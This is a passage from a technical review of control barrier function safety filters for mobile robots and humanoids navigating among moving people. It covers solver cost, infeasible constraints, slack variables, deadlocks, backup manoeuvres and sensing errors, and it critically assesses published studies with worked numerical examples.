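With a barrier function based on squared distance and a velocity-controlled robot, each continuous-time constraint allows a half-plane of velocities. The intersection of these half-planes is convex, so a QP solver finds the best action or shows that none exists.

The discrete-time condition applies to the next position instead. In the first worked example, h is 3 and must be at least 2.7 after 0.1 seconds, so the robot must end the step at least 1.92 m from the obstacle's centre. The region outside that disc is not convex. With several obstacles, the permitted actions can form separate regions, and a solver may stop in one that doesn't contain the best action.

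For a slow robot and a short step, the difference is small. The discrete condition limits the forward speed to 0.76 m/s if the robot drives straight ahead and to 0.80 m/s if it also moves sideways at 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.75 m/s for the linear condition in both cases. The linear condition is also on the safe side. If both velocities stay constant during the step, then

h(next) = h + ḣΔt + ‖v‖²Δt²

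The last term is never negative, so any velocity that meets the linear condition also meets the discrete one with ρ = 1 − α₀Δt.

The 2025 crowd controller can't use this shortcut directly, because its robot takes acceleration commands. The controller has to solve a non-convex problem in which each sample of the obstacle's position shifts the excluded disc. A solver can fail to find a solution to such a problem even when one exists, so the adaptive rule may sometimes raise β unnecessarily.

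### The cost of searching for a risk level

The adaptive rule also requires a separate optimization for each candidate value, so a grid of 20 values requires 20 optimizations per control step. Running them in parallel helps only if the robot has enough processor cores. Wang and colleagues report no computing times.

Binary search would need far fewer tests. Raising β only loosens the constraints, so if one candidate is feasible, every larger one is too. Five tests are enough for a grid of 20, although they have to run one after another.

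With the closed-form Gaussian constraint, a single linear program can replace the grid. The multiplier κ appears in each constraint only in the term κσ, so a solver can treat κ as a third variable and maximise it. The largest feasible κ corresponds to the smallest feasible β, and one QP then finds the action closest to the nominal one. In *DiffCVaR*, the policy outputs the risk levels, so the filter solves only one QP per step.

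### Replacing the solver with formulas

Once the filter knows which constraints bind at the solution, it can calculate the action directly. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the vectors aᵢ of the binding constraints, and let b contain their limits. Then

λ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(b − Aū), and u = ū + Aᵀλ

The guess is correct if the rows of A are linearly independent, no multiplier in λ is negative, and u satisfies all the other constraints. In the earlier example with two stationary obstacles, guessing that both constraints bind gives multipliers of 0.23 and 0.08 and the correct action, (0.75, 1.25) m/s.

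Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, use these tests to avoid most calls to a solver. Their filter first tries the set of constraints that was binding at the previous step and looks for a new set only if that one fails. They prove that the result is the exact QP solution if the QP is feasible and the binding constraints are linearly independent.

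In a simulation of three drones flying among 16 obstacles, with 54 barrier constraints and 18 limits on the action, the filter needed the solver in only 112 of 2,000 steps. It was 6.74 times as fast on average as a filter that called the solver at every step, but its longest step was no shorter. When the set of binding constraints changes, the filter has to run the solver after the failed test. In a crowd, this will often happen just as a new person gets in the way.

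The filter can also work without a solver by trying every possible set of binding constraints. Mestres and colleagues compared this method with OSQP, a widely used QP solver, on 500 random problems of each size. Trying every set was faster for problems with many action components and few constraints. OSQP was faster for problems with few action components and many constraints, which is the usual case in a crowd. But when the action has two components, at most two linearly independent constraints can bind. For nine constraints, that leaves 46 sets to try instead of 512, so the comparison probably overstates how long this method would take for a wheeled robot.

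Trying 46 sets takes at most a few thousand multiplications. Yang and colleagues give limited computing power as one reason to remove the filter at deployment, but their humanoid policy has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and the connections between those layers alone require about 164,000 multiplications per action. A small QP should add little to that. A better argument against a solver is that it may occasionally take too long or make a numerical error. Mestres and colleagues point out that an aircraft manufacturer would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario. When the number of sets to try is fixed, the maximum amount of computation is known in advance.

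### Hundreds of millions of solves in training

In *DODGER*, the training program recomputes the filter's correction five times for each high-level action. Park and colleagues' training converged after about 114 million high-level actions, which required solving about 570 million QPs. At one millisecond per QP, this would take a single processor core 6.6 days. Parallel computing shortens that time, but the filter can still take up a large part of training.

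Yang and colleagues used a single constraint, based on the smallest distance to any obstacle or wall, so they could use the one-line formula instead of a solver. Mestres and colleagues applied their faster method to the same kind of navigation task with a separate constraint for each obstacle. Each training iteration covered ten steps in each of 4,096 parallel environments, or 40,960 filtered actions. Over ten trials, the average iteration took considerably less time with their method than with a QP solver, and the time saved grew as they added obstacles.

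Computing time for the whole batch does not fall in proportion to the time saved per robot. If the simulated robots needed the solver as rarely as the drones did, about 230 of the 4,096 would still need it at each step, and the simulation could not advance until the solver had finished with them.

### Merging many constraints into one

A designer can also combine all the barriers into one smooth function and apply the one-line formula to that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, use

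h = −(1/θ) ln(e^(−θh₁) + … + e^(−θh_N))

where θ is a positive constant. The merged h never exceeds the smallest hᵢ and is never more than (ln N)/θ below it. If h is nonnegative, all the separate barriers are therefore nonnegative too. (Xinyi Wang, the first author of *DiffCVaR*, is one of the authors.)

They compared the average solving time per training step of their formula with that of two differentiable solvers on a task with stationary obstacles. The solvers were the batched QP solver from Amos and Kolter's *OptNet* and CVXPYLayer, a more general tool.

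| Method | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 30 constraints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merged constraint | 0.018 s | 0.024 s | 0.043 s |
| Batched QP solver | 0.13 s | 0.25 s | 0.40 s |
| CVXPYLayer | 0.84 s | 1.45 s | 2.26 s |

Solving with the merged constraint was 7 to 10 times as fast as with the batched solver. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. With three constraints and full-length episodes, solving would take about 1 hour with the merged constraint, 7 hours with the batched solver and 47 hours with CVXPYLayer. These figures are a poor guide to computing time on a robot, because a deployed filter solves for one state at a time and needs no gradients.

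The merged filter is faster partly because it solves a different problem. With θ = 2, the value used in the experiments, and a combined radius of 1 m, a robot passing midway between two people needs their centres to be at least 2.32 m apart instead of 2 m. A larger θ reduces this extra spacing but makes the filter switch more abruptly from one obstacle to another.

The merged constraint also limits only a weighted average of the separate rates of change. Suppose one person is 2 m to the robot's left and another is 2 m to its right, both approaching at 0.7 m/s. With a gain of 1, the separate constraints allow the robot to move toward either person at up to 0.05 m/s. In the merged constraint, the two gradients cancel, so with θ = 2 it is violated whatever action the robot takes. The formula makes no correction when the gradient is zero, so it would leave a nominal action of 1.5 m/s toward one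 of them unchanged.

This failure cannot happen with stationary obstacles while the merged h is positive. Wang and colleagues recorded no safety violations during training or in 200 test trials. They leave limits on the robot's action to future work. Mestres and colleagues also warn that merging can shrink the safe set and does not guarantee that the QP is feasible.

### Leaving some people out

The simplest way to make a QP smaller is to leave out some obstacles. The revised *DiffCVaR* includes only the three nearest, so its QP has at most nine motion constraints regardless of crowd size. *DODGER* includes up to ten obstacles within 5 m, prioritizing those that are close or moving most directly toward the robot.

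The robot sometimes has to limit its motion because of someone other than the nearest person. In the example with two still obstacles, the one at (−1, 1.5) m is slightly closer than the one at (2, 0) m. A filter that accounted for only the closer obstacle would leave the proposed velocity of (1.5, 1.5) m/s unchanged, although the other obstacle limits the forward speed to 0.75 m/s. The error would last only about 0.17 seconds, until the obstacle ahead became the nearest.

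A longer delay is more serious when people are moving. If someone is walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.75 m/s when that person is 2 m away. If three closer people keep this person out of the QP until the distance is 1.5 m, the robot has to retreat at 1.08 m/s.

*DODGER*'s limit of ten obstacles would often have excluded some. When Park and colleagues removed the limit to test the trained policy, 68.65% of decisions involved more than ten obstacles, and the average was 12.54. The test measured how well the policy handled more observations. It had no run-time QP, so it does not show how much a filter's performance suffers from ignoring obstacles beyond the limit.

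With 20 obstacles, the revised *DiffCVaR* succeeded in 97.0% of runs, collided in 2.6% and timed out in 0.4%. With 30 obstacles and a QP of the same size, it succeeded in 88.2%, collided in 7.8% and timed out in 4.0%. A denser crowd is harder to cross whatever the QP's size, and Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of obstacles in the QP, so the effect of leaving some out is unknown.

A filter could check everyone and still keep most QPs small. It would solve the QP for a few people, test the resulting action against everyone else's constraints, and solve again only if the action violated one. An action that violates none is also the exact solution of the full QP, because adding constraints cannot produce a closer action. With 17 people left out of the first QP and three modes each, the test takes 51 dot products. In *DiffCVaR*, the designer would also have to reserve part of the risk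 budget for the people left out.

### Comparison with predictive control

Model predictive control solves a larger optimization problem than the filter because it plans several steps at once. A plan of 20 steps with two action components has 40 action variables. Keeping each step clear of three people, with three modes each, takes 180 constraints, compared with the filter's nine. With 20 people, model predictive control has 1,200 constraints and the filter has 60. If the constraints keep the robot's planned positions outside discs, the problem is also non-convex, and a common approach is to solve a series of simpler approximations.

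Park and colleagues mention as a drawback of predictive control that its computation grows with the planning horizon and the number of obstacles, but they give no measured times. These counts alone don't show that predictive control is too slow for a 0.1-second step. The extra computation also lets the robot recognise that a gap will close before it gets there. A CBF filter uses only the current rate of change, so the policy has to learn to anticipate such events in training.

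In principle, a designer could compute in advance every state from which a collision is unavoidable and store the result for the robot to look up. Standard methods do this on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid would have a million points for the three-variable car that Park and colleagues used to test *DODGER*'s critic, and ten billion for their five-variable navigation model. Including a pedestrian's velocity would make the grid larger still.

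## When no permitted action is safe: infeasibility, slack and standstill

The CBF safety theorem requires every state in the safe set to have a permitted action within the robot's real speed and acceleration limits. Kim argues that many papers use a geometric barrier, such as the distance to an obstacle, and assume this condition holds without checking it. The guarantee is then circular, because it assumes that some controller can keep the robot safe. In Kim's deliberately extreme example, a robot touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light. The distance barrier is zero, so the state counts as safe, and the unchecked assumption implies that a controller can still keep the robot out of the wall.

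### Braking distance

Suppose a robot can brake at up to 3 m/s² and is moving at 1.5 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. It needs 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m to stop. At a clearance of 0.2 m, a barrier that depends only on distance is still positive, but the robot will hit the obstacle at about 1 m/s even under full braking. For this robot, the distance barrier is only a candidate CBF, because its safe set includes states from which a collision is unavoidable.

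Subtracting the braking distance removes those states. Let c be the clearance, s the closing speed and a the maximum deceleration:

h = c − s²/(2a)

When the robot brakes with deceleration u, c falls at rate s and s falls at rate u, so ḣ = −s + su/a. Full braking gives ḣ = 0, which meets the CBF condition wherever h ≥ 0, so h is a valid CBF for a single still obstacle straight ahead.

The designer can also keep the distance barrier h = c, use its higher-order form and limit the gain α₁. The first condition of that form limits the closing speed to α₁c, and a robot that follows this limit exactly has to decelerate at α₁s. With a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s², it can do so at every speed up to 1.5 m/s only if α₁ is at most 3/1.5 = 2 per second. With that gain, the robot needs 0.75 m of clearance at full speed, twice its stopping distance.

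Kim's simulations with ten still obstacles show a similar interaction between gain and speed. With both gains at 3 and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², no runs ended in a collision at a top speed of 1 m/s, but 30% to 33% did at top speeds of 2 to 5 m/s. Across all the gains and speeds tested, the QP became infeasible in at most 8% of runs, while collision rates reached 82%. A low rate of infeasibility is therefore poor evidence that a candidate CBF is valid.

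Input-constrained CBFs, which Agrawal and Panagou introduced in 2021, offer a more general way to build actuator limits into the barrier. The designer derives a sequence of functions from h, each time assuming the least favourable permitted action, and keeps only the states where all of them are nonnegative. The designer must still verify that every remaining state has a permitted action that keeps the system in this set, which is hard when the state includes the positions and velocities of a whole crowd.

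### Why instant stopping makes the test easy

Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays in the safe set when the command is zero. A velocity-controlled robot among stationary obstacles is passively safe, and so is a robot arm whose model takes joint velocities as the command. Kim simulated a three-joint arm of this kind and recorded no collisions under either a CBF or the crude rule that only forbids overlap at the next step.

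Kim describes a common mismatch in which a paper states its theory for robots in general, uses a distance barrier, and then tests it on a velocity-controlled robot. Success in such a test is weak evidence that the method would work on a robot with inertia. The wheeled robot in *DiffCVaR* also sets its forward speed directly, so in simulation it can go from 1.5 m/s to zero in one 0.1-second step. A robot that brakes at 3 m/s² would need five steps. The *DiffCVaR* experiments therefore don't test whether the filter leaves enough room to brake.

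Moving obstacles are a problem for a velocity-controlled robot and a harder one for a robot with inertia. If a person walking at 1 m/s and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s approach each other head-on, the closing speed is 2.5 m/s. With a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s², the robot needs 2.5²/(2 × 3) = 1.04 m of clearance to bring the closing speed to zero, and by then it is reversing at 1 m/s. If it cannot reverse that fast, no clearance is enough unless the robot or the person moves aside.

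### Constraints that conflict

Several constraints may have no common solution even if the robot could satisfy each one separately. For example, suppose a velocity-controlled robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s is midway between two people, each 2 m away and approaching at 0.8 m/s. The combined radius is 1 m and the gain is 1, as before. The constraint for the person on the right is vₓ ≤ −0.05 m/s and the constraint for the person on the left is vₓ ≥ 0.05 m/s, so no velocity satisfies both.

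A collision can still be avoidable when the QP is infeasible. Here, if the robot moves sideways at 1.5 m/s and the people keep walking straight, it never comes closer than 1.76 m to either person's centre. The QP rules out this escape because each constraint depends on how fast a distance is changing now, and sideways motion does not change either distance at first.

With a gain of 2, the constraints would allow any vₓ between −0.7 and 0.7 m/s. This would remove the conflict, but a robot with inertia might then brake too late.

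### What the filter can do without a solution

The most common remedy is to add a slack variable δᵢ to each constraint and charge a price for using it:

minimise ½‖u − ū‖² + (w/2) Σ δᵢ² subject to aᵢ·u ≥ bᵢ − δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0

This problem always has a solution, but the result depends on the nominal action and the weight w. If the policy proposes moving sideways at 1.5 m/s in the example above, the filter uses a slack of 0.2 for each person and leaves the action unchanged, so the robot escapes. If the policy proposes moving straight at one of them at 1.5 m/s, the filter almost stops the robot when w = 100 but lets it move toward that person at 0.55 m/s when w = 0.1.

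A quadratic penalty on the slack δ also relaxes constraints that the robot could have met. In the first worked example, with a still obstacle 2 m ahead, the filter without slack reduces the speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.75 m/s. With slack and w = 0.1, it allows 1.04 m/s. With w = 100, the speed exceeds 0.75 m/s by less than 1 mm/s. A penalty proportional to δ avoids this error if its coefficient is larger than the constraint's multiplier, which is 3/16 in this example.

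Using slack doesn't necessarily cause a collision. If the slack never exceeds δ, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −α₀h − δ, and a robot that starts safe keeps h at or above −δ/α₀. A limit of 0.2 would let the two centres come within 0.89 m, an overlap of up to 11 cm. The designer could allow for this overlap with a larger radius, but would first have to prove a limit on the slack, because unbounded slack gives no lower bound on h.

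Raising the risk level β also loosens the constraints, but it weakens the guarantee. In their 2025 crowd study, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there may still be no solution at the highest β they allow, as in the earlier example of a person approaching at 1.3 m/s.

A designer might instead command the robot to stop. For a velocity-controlled robot among still obstacles, this always satisfies the constraints. In a moving crowd, stopping relies on people to walk around the robot, and the simulated obstacles in these studies do not. Requiring the robot to be stationary before any contact may be a reasonable safety goal, but it is weaker than keeping h ≥ 0.

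### How often the constraints fail

Park and colleagues needed slack for 0.4% of the training QPs in *DODGER*. The training program solved 50 QPs per second of simulated motion, so this is an average of two cases in a ten-second run. These cases probably cluster in a few difficult encounters, so this figure doesn't give the share of affected runs. The task was also fairly easy, because the obstacles moved at up to 0.6 m/s and the robot could drive forward at up to 2 m/s.

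Wang and colleagues say *DiffCVaR* needs slack because of fast, uncooperative obstacles. They do not report how often the deployed filter uses slack, so it is unclear how much of a typical trip their probability bound covers. They also blame infeasibility for the poor results of the methods without learning, which collided in 43% to 48% of runs, but they give no infeasibility rates for them. Another possible cause is that these controllers plan only the next action.

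Kim's crowd simulation shows how many collisions can remain with a filter in place. Kim trained two policies for a velocity-controlled robot, both using a graph encoder to process the crowd. One was trained with an ordinary navigation reward, and the other with an added penalty for violating the barrier condition. Kim then tested each policy with and without the same CBF filter, in 500 runs with 20 moving obstacles. Every run ended in success or a collision.

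| Training reward | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter nearly halved the ordinary policy's collision rate, and the difference is too large to be chance. The effect of the penalty is less certain, because the gaps of 3.8 percentage points without the filter and 1.0 with it could easily arise by chance.

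Kim suggests several reasons for the remaining collisions, including the 0.1-second control step, numerical tolerances, and constraints that cannot all be met within the robot's speed limit. The study does not separate their effects.

These results also suggest roughly how the baseline missing from the *DiffCVaR* comparison, a graph-encoder policy with a post-hoc filter, would perform. In Kim's test, the filter raised the ordinary policy's success rate from 80.6% to 89.2%. This is close to the 87% estimated in the earlier discussion of *DiffCVaR*, although Kim's robot could move in any direction and the *DiffCVaR* robot could not.

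### Safe but stuck

A filter can also satisfy every constraint and leave the robot standing still. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study a nominal controller that would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no obstacles. They prove that adding a filter can create new resting points only at the edge of the safe set. For a velocity-controlled robot, these are the places where the robot touches the obstacle and the nominal velocity points straight into it. Changing h or the gain does not move them as long as the safe set stays the same.

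Assuming each such point is either stable or a saddle, a single bounded obstacle in the plane creates an odd number of them, so at least one. If there is only one, it is a saddle, which the robot leaves after a small push in almost any direction along the obstacle's edge. Each additional pair consists of a saddle and a stable point, and the robot returns to the stable point after a small push.

In the first worked example, with the goal at (5, 0) m, the resting point is at (1, 0) m, directly in front of the obstacle. If the robot is slightly to one side of this point and the nominal controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s toward the goal, the sideways offset grows tenfold in about two seconds. A little sensor noise would therefore be enough to free the robot.

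Two people standing close together can create a stable trap. If they stand at (2, 0.8) and (2, −0.8) m, again with a combined radius of 1 m, the robot cannot fit between them. If it heads for the goal, it comes to rest near (1.4, 0) m, in the notch where the two forbidden circles meet. At that point, the filter reduces any proposed velocity within 53° of straight ahead to zero. If the policy instead proposes 1.5 m/s at 60°, the robot backs out at 0.18 m/s, so the policy has to learn to propose such velocities.

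A single round obstacle can also create a stable trap if the controller pulls the robot sideways strongly enough. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) demonstrates this with a QP that uses a soft constraint for decreasing a function V in place of a separate nominal action. V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. In the paper's example, the goal is at the origin, V = 3x₁² + ½x₂², and an obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3).

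A robot approaching from above gets stuck at (0, 4.5). Suppose it follows the steepest descent of V, with velocity (−6x₁, −x₂). If it is 0.01 to the right of the resting point, the horizontal component pulls it back at 0.06 per second. The downward component pushes it outward along the curved edge at only 0.03 per second, so it returns. With V = ½x₁² + ½x₂², the inward pull would be only 0.01 per second, so the robot would slide around the obstacle.

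Reis and colleagues remove these resting points by rotating V when the robot is near the obstacle, so that the direction of steepest descent no longer points straight into it. Every trajectory in their simulations then reached the goal. The rotation angle is an extra state variable in the controller, so the count of resting points for a plain filter does not apply. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) also locates all the resting points of such a QP and proposes a modified version.

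A robot can also keep moving without ever reaching the goal. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the system circles on the obstacle's surface forever, whatever the gain. They prove that a large enough gain prevents such loops in two dimensions. This is another reason to choose a high gain, but limited braking requires a low one.

### Waiting in a crowd and closed gaps

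In a moving crowd, a resting point usually disappears when the person who caused it walks on, so the robot is only delayed. This waiting may partly explain why *DiffCVaR*'s successful trips averaged 14.4 seconds in the ablation, compared with 6.4 seconds for the graph-encoder policy alone.

Safety margins can also close a gap that the robot could physically pass through. The MSc thesis *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) tests this in simulation with fixed obstacles and an uncertain position estimate. A robot 1.41 m across its diagonal had to pass through six openings between 1.75 and 2.50 m wide. With a margin that allowed for the worst possible error at every point, it needed an average of 0.97 m of extra width and got stuck before the goal.

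The thesis's remedy uses a smaller margin where the position estimate is better. When progress stalls near an obstacle, it also lowers the robot's speed limit and reduces the margin further by ignoring the most extreme estimates of how fast the terms in the barrier condition can change. With this remedy, the robot needed only 0.34 m of extra width and reached the goal without a collision. However, the worst-case safety proof applies only when the filter ignores none of those estimates, so the robot loses the guarantee when the filter ignores some to get it through the tightest gaps. When van Dolderen increased the maximum noise by 50%, the robot got stuck again. The main comparison used three runs per method, and the noise test used one run per noise level.

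### Keeping an escape manoeuvre ready

A backup filter does not need a formula describing every safe state. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as driving to a side room and waiting, and a terminal set where that policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot from it to the terminal set without a collision. For a robot moving at speed v toward a still obstacle, with maximum deceleration a, full braking is such a policy, and the recoverable states are those with at least v²/(2a) of clearance.

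Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three ways to use a backup policy:

- A backup CBF simulates the backup policy from the current state and uses a QP to keep the robot in the recoverable set. The QP can change the nominal action slightly without switching to the backup.
- Model predictive shielding simulates one control step of the nominal policy followed by the backup policy. If this trajectory is safe, the robot takes the nominal action. Otherwise it executes the backup.
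- Gatekeeper tries many switching times and looks for the longest stretch of the nominal policy that can safely end in the backup.

All three depend on finding a safe manoeuvre before the robot needs it. If the model is correct and the robot starts with a valid manoeuvre, shielding and gatekeeper can always continue with the last one that passed their check. Gatekeeper accepts the nominal action whenever shielding does, because its candidates include switching to the safe manoeuvre after one step.

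The first crowd-like test takes place in a hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, so the robot can't pass or outrun it. The second test simulates a car on a five-lane road. The car's own lane is clear, but its backup manoeuvre is to change to a lane farther over, and another vehicle is between the car and that lane.

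| Method | Hallway: nominal action kept | Hallway: goal reached | Road: nominal action kept |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket because they required an escape almost immediately. Gatekeeper waited for the obstacle to pass, then found that the robot could continue far enough to reach a safe place to stop. On the road, the other two methods changed lanes although driving straight on was safe. When Kim and colleagues checked gatekeeper's candidates in parallel, it averaged 1.3 milliseconds per step in the hallway, well within the 0.1-second control interval.

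These results are averages over only five trials per scenario, and Dimitra Panagou, a co-author, also helped develop gatekeeper. But the difference in the hallway follows from how the methods work. A shorter search horizon would reduce gatekeeper's advantage, and a poor backup policy would limit all three methods.

The requirements of any backup filter are hard to meet in a crowd. The terminal set has to be a place where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, but an open square full of people who ignore the robot may have no such place. The filter must also predict the obstacles' motion for the whole manoeuvre. In the hallway test, gatekeeper looked up to 10 seconds ahead, then allowed another 12 for the backup. If a person's constant walking velocity is uncertain by 0.2 m/s, their position is uncertain by 2 m after 10 seconds and by 4.4 m after 22. A filter that allows for all that uncertainty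 may find no valid manoeuvre.

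## When the filter is misinformed: sensing, prediction and model errors

A filter with a feasible QP keeps the robot clear of the obstacles in its input if they move as predicted and the robot follows its commands. On a real robot, a tracker estimates where people are and how fast they move, usually from a camera or a lidar (a laser range sensor). A predictor supplies the distribution of their future motion, and the wheels or legs carry out the command imperfectly. Errors in tracking, prediction or execution can lead the QP to return an unsafe action that still satisfies every constraint.

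### How errors reach the constraint

The table uses the earlier worked example, with an obstacle 2 m ahead, a combined radius of 1 m and a gain of 1. Each row introduces one error. The last column shows how far the robot and the obstacle would overlap when the gap stopped closing, if the error persisted and the policy kept commanding forward motion.

| Error | Forward speed the filter permits | Correct limit | Final overlap |
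|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle reported 10 cm too far away | 0.81 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 10 cm |
| Combined radius 10 cm too small | 0.80 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 10 cm |
| Person approaching at 0.3 m/s, reported as still | 0.75 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 26 cm |
| Person approaching at 1 m/s, position 0.2 s out of date | −0.13 m/s | −0.25 m/s | 20 cm |
| Robot moves forward 0.1 m/s faster than commanded | 0.75 m/s | 0.65 m/s | 10 cm |

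An error in an obstacle's position or size causes an equally large overlap, which a margin as large as the error prevents. An error in the obstacle's velocity changes the permitted speed by the full error at every distance. The robot's own tracking error has the same effect, because the constraint depends on relative velocity. Doubling the gain would cut the overlap in the third row from 26 to 14 cm, but the robot would brake later.

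Errors that overstate the collision risk make the robot too cautious. If the tracker reports that a stationary person is approaching at 1 m/s, the filter makes the robot retreat at 0.25 m/s or faster instead of letting it advance at up to 0.75 m/s. In a crowd, this false constraint can conflict with the constraint from someone behind the robot and make the quadratic program (QP) infeasible.

A person's velocity is harder to measure than their position. If each position reading has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the velocity calculated from two readings 0.1 seconds apart has a standard deviation of 0.71 m/s. Readings one second apart reduce this to 0.07 m/s, but they give the average velocity over that second, which is out of date if the person has just turned. Smoothing therefore reduces noise but adds delay. A known delay is easier to handle, because the filter can predict where the robot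 and the people will be when the command takes effect. Molnar and colleagues' method for moving obstacles does this and adds a margin for prediction errors.

An obstacle that the sensors miss adds no constraint to the QP. If a person approaching at 1 m/s steps out from behind a pillar 1.5 m away, and the robot can reverse at only 0.5 m/s, the QP is infeasible as soon as the robot detects them.

### A humanoid among five pedestrians

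Park and colleagues encountered several of these errors when they tested *DODGER* on a real Unitree G1 humanoid with five people walking around it. They ran the policy without a filter and used the parabolic barrier only to monitor the run. They had trained this version of the policy with obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s.

The smallest barrier value fell below zero around three points in the run. At the first, the lidar-based detector had merged two people into one nearly stationary obstacle. The tracker registered changes in the obstacle's estimated size as motion and produced a false velocity. At the second, the barrier became negative for another pedestrian, whose estimated speed of 0.895 m/s was above the training limit. The third involved the first two people again. They moved apart about 3.2 seconds into the run, but the detector separated them only later. One of them, still almost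 stationary, briefly appeared to be approaching the robot, which caused the lowest barrier value of the run.

The robot reached its goal without a collision. Its estimated clearance stayed positive throughout, although the estimate came from the same imperfect detector. A negative parabolic barrier value means that the robot and a person are approaching each other too fast for the distance between them, which can happen without contact. In the two episodes with false velocities, the barrier value probably overstated the danger.

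This run shows that a policy trained in simulation can cope with at least some real detection errors. It gives little evidence of how often the policy would fail, since a robot that collides in half its runs still has an even chance of completing any one of them safely. It also doesn't show whether a filter would have helped, because the same inputs could have led a filter to make the robot brake or swerve for someone who was standing still. Park and colleagues could partly check this by running the recorded inputs through a filter, although the recording would not show how people would have reacted to the robot's changed motion.

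### When the motion distribution is wrong

The simulations in *DiffCVaR* avoid prediction errors of this kind because Wang and colleagues gave the filter the true parameters of each obstacle's Gaussian mixture to isolate the effect of the safety layer. They also assumed that the robot could observe each obstacle's current state. They suggest that a learned predictor such as Trajectron++ could supply the mixture on a real robot.

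Their reported out-of-distribution tests change the obstacles' number, size or avoidance rule, but none gives the filter deliberately incorrect mode probabilities, means or standard deviations.

Suppose the filter uses a prediction that a person will approach at 1 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If the prediction is correct, the constraint at β = 0.1 leaves a 4% chance of violating the barrier condition, as calculated earlier. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 m/s, the chance is 19%, nearly twice the permitted 10%. If the standard deviation is right but the person approaches at 1.3 m/s on average, the chance is 40%. The policy could have chosen a smaller β, but it would have needed information that the prediction was unreliable.

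Safaoui and Summers' test with wrong predictions, described earlier, changed only the distribution's shape. A more demanding test of *DiffCVaR* would shift the means, shrink the standard deviations or leave out one of the swerving modes, and then measure how quickly collisions increase.

### Widening the barrier for estimation error

If the designer can bound the error in the robot's estimated state, the filter can allow for every true state within that bound. A measurement-robust CBF does this by subtracting a margin from the left-hand side of the barrier condition:

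ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

Here ε is the largest possible estimation error. L₁ bounds how much the terms without the action can change per metre of error, and L₂ does the same for the terms that multiply the action.

Suppose the estimated position in the example with a stationary obstacle may be wrong by 10 cm. In the worst case the obstacle is 1.9 m away, and the correct speed limit is 0.69 m/s. The largest rates of change within 10 cm of the estimate give L₁ = 4.2 and L₂ = 2, and with these values the measurement-robust condition limits the speed to 0.61 m/s. This limit is lower because the condition bounds each term separately. The condition becomes much more conservative if the designer uses a single L₁ for the whole 12 m square. L₁ is then about 34, and the robot has to back away from the obstacle at about 0.1 m/s.

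Van Dolderen tried to reduce this problem in the simulations with narrow gaps described earlier. Simulated beacons made the position estimate more accurate in some places than in others. The three filters compared in the thesis needed different amounts of extra width to pass between obstacles.

| Margin | Row of narrow gaps | Cluttered space |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest error and rates of change anywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
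| Local error, largest rates of change anywhere | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
| Local error, local rates and adjustable risk | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

Most of the improvement came from using the local error. The remaining reduction still mattered because the robot also got stuck with the second filter. These simulations used a known noise map, but a real robot would need a reliable estimate of its own error at each location to get the same benefit.

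The noise was also Gaussian, so its size had no upper limit. Van Dolderen set the bound at three standard deviations and describes the result as a 99.7% guarantee. But the simulated robot updated its position estimate 50 times a second, so if the errors were independent, an estimate would exceed a 99.7% bound about once every seven seconds. One such error would rarely cause a collision, but the worst-case proof no longer covers the whole trip.

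### Constraints built directly from range readings

Long and colleagues avoid fitting circles to people, a step that caused some of the trouble in the *DODGER* trial. Their filter calculates the barrier value and its rates of change from individual lidar points. It combines these with several samples of the robot's possible position and selects the five points where the barrier condition is closest to failing. It then imposes a distributionally robust constraint on those five, with a risk tolerance of 0.1. The filter still needs the points' velocities, which could come from radar, a lidar that measures speed or a separate estimation algorithm.

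The tests used a simulated room with moving pedestrians, lidar noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 1,000 trials per method. The pedestrians moved at up to 1 m/s and the robot at up to 1.2 m/s. The path planner ignored the pedestrians, so avoiding them depended entirely on the filter.

| Filter | Success | Stuck | Collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distributionally robust | 93.2% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
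| Barrier from a learned distance map | 60.5% | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| Plain CBF | 61.7% | 8.5% | 29.8% |

The robust filter had far fewer collisions than the plain CBF and took only slightly longer to compute, at 7.3 milliseconds per step compared with 6.6. However, the plain filter used only the closest lidar point, while the robust filter used five, so part of the advantage may come from considering more of the surroundings. Testing a plain filter with constraints for the same five points would show how large that part is.

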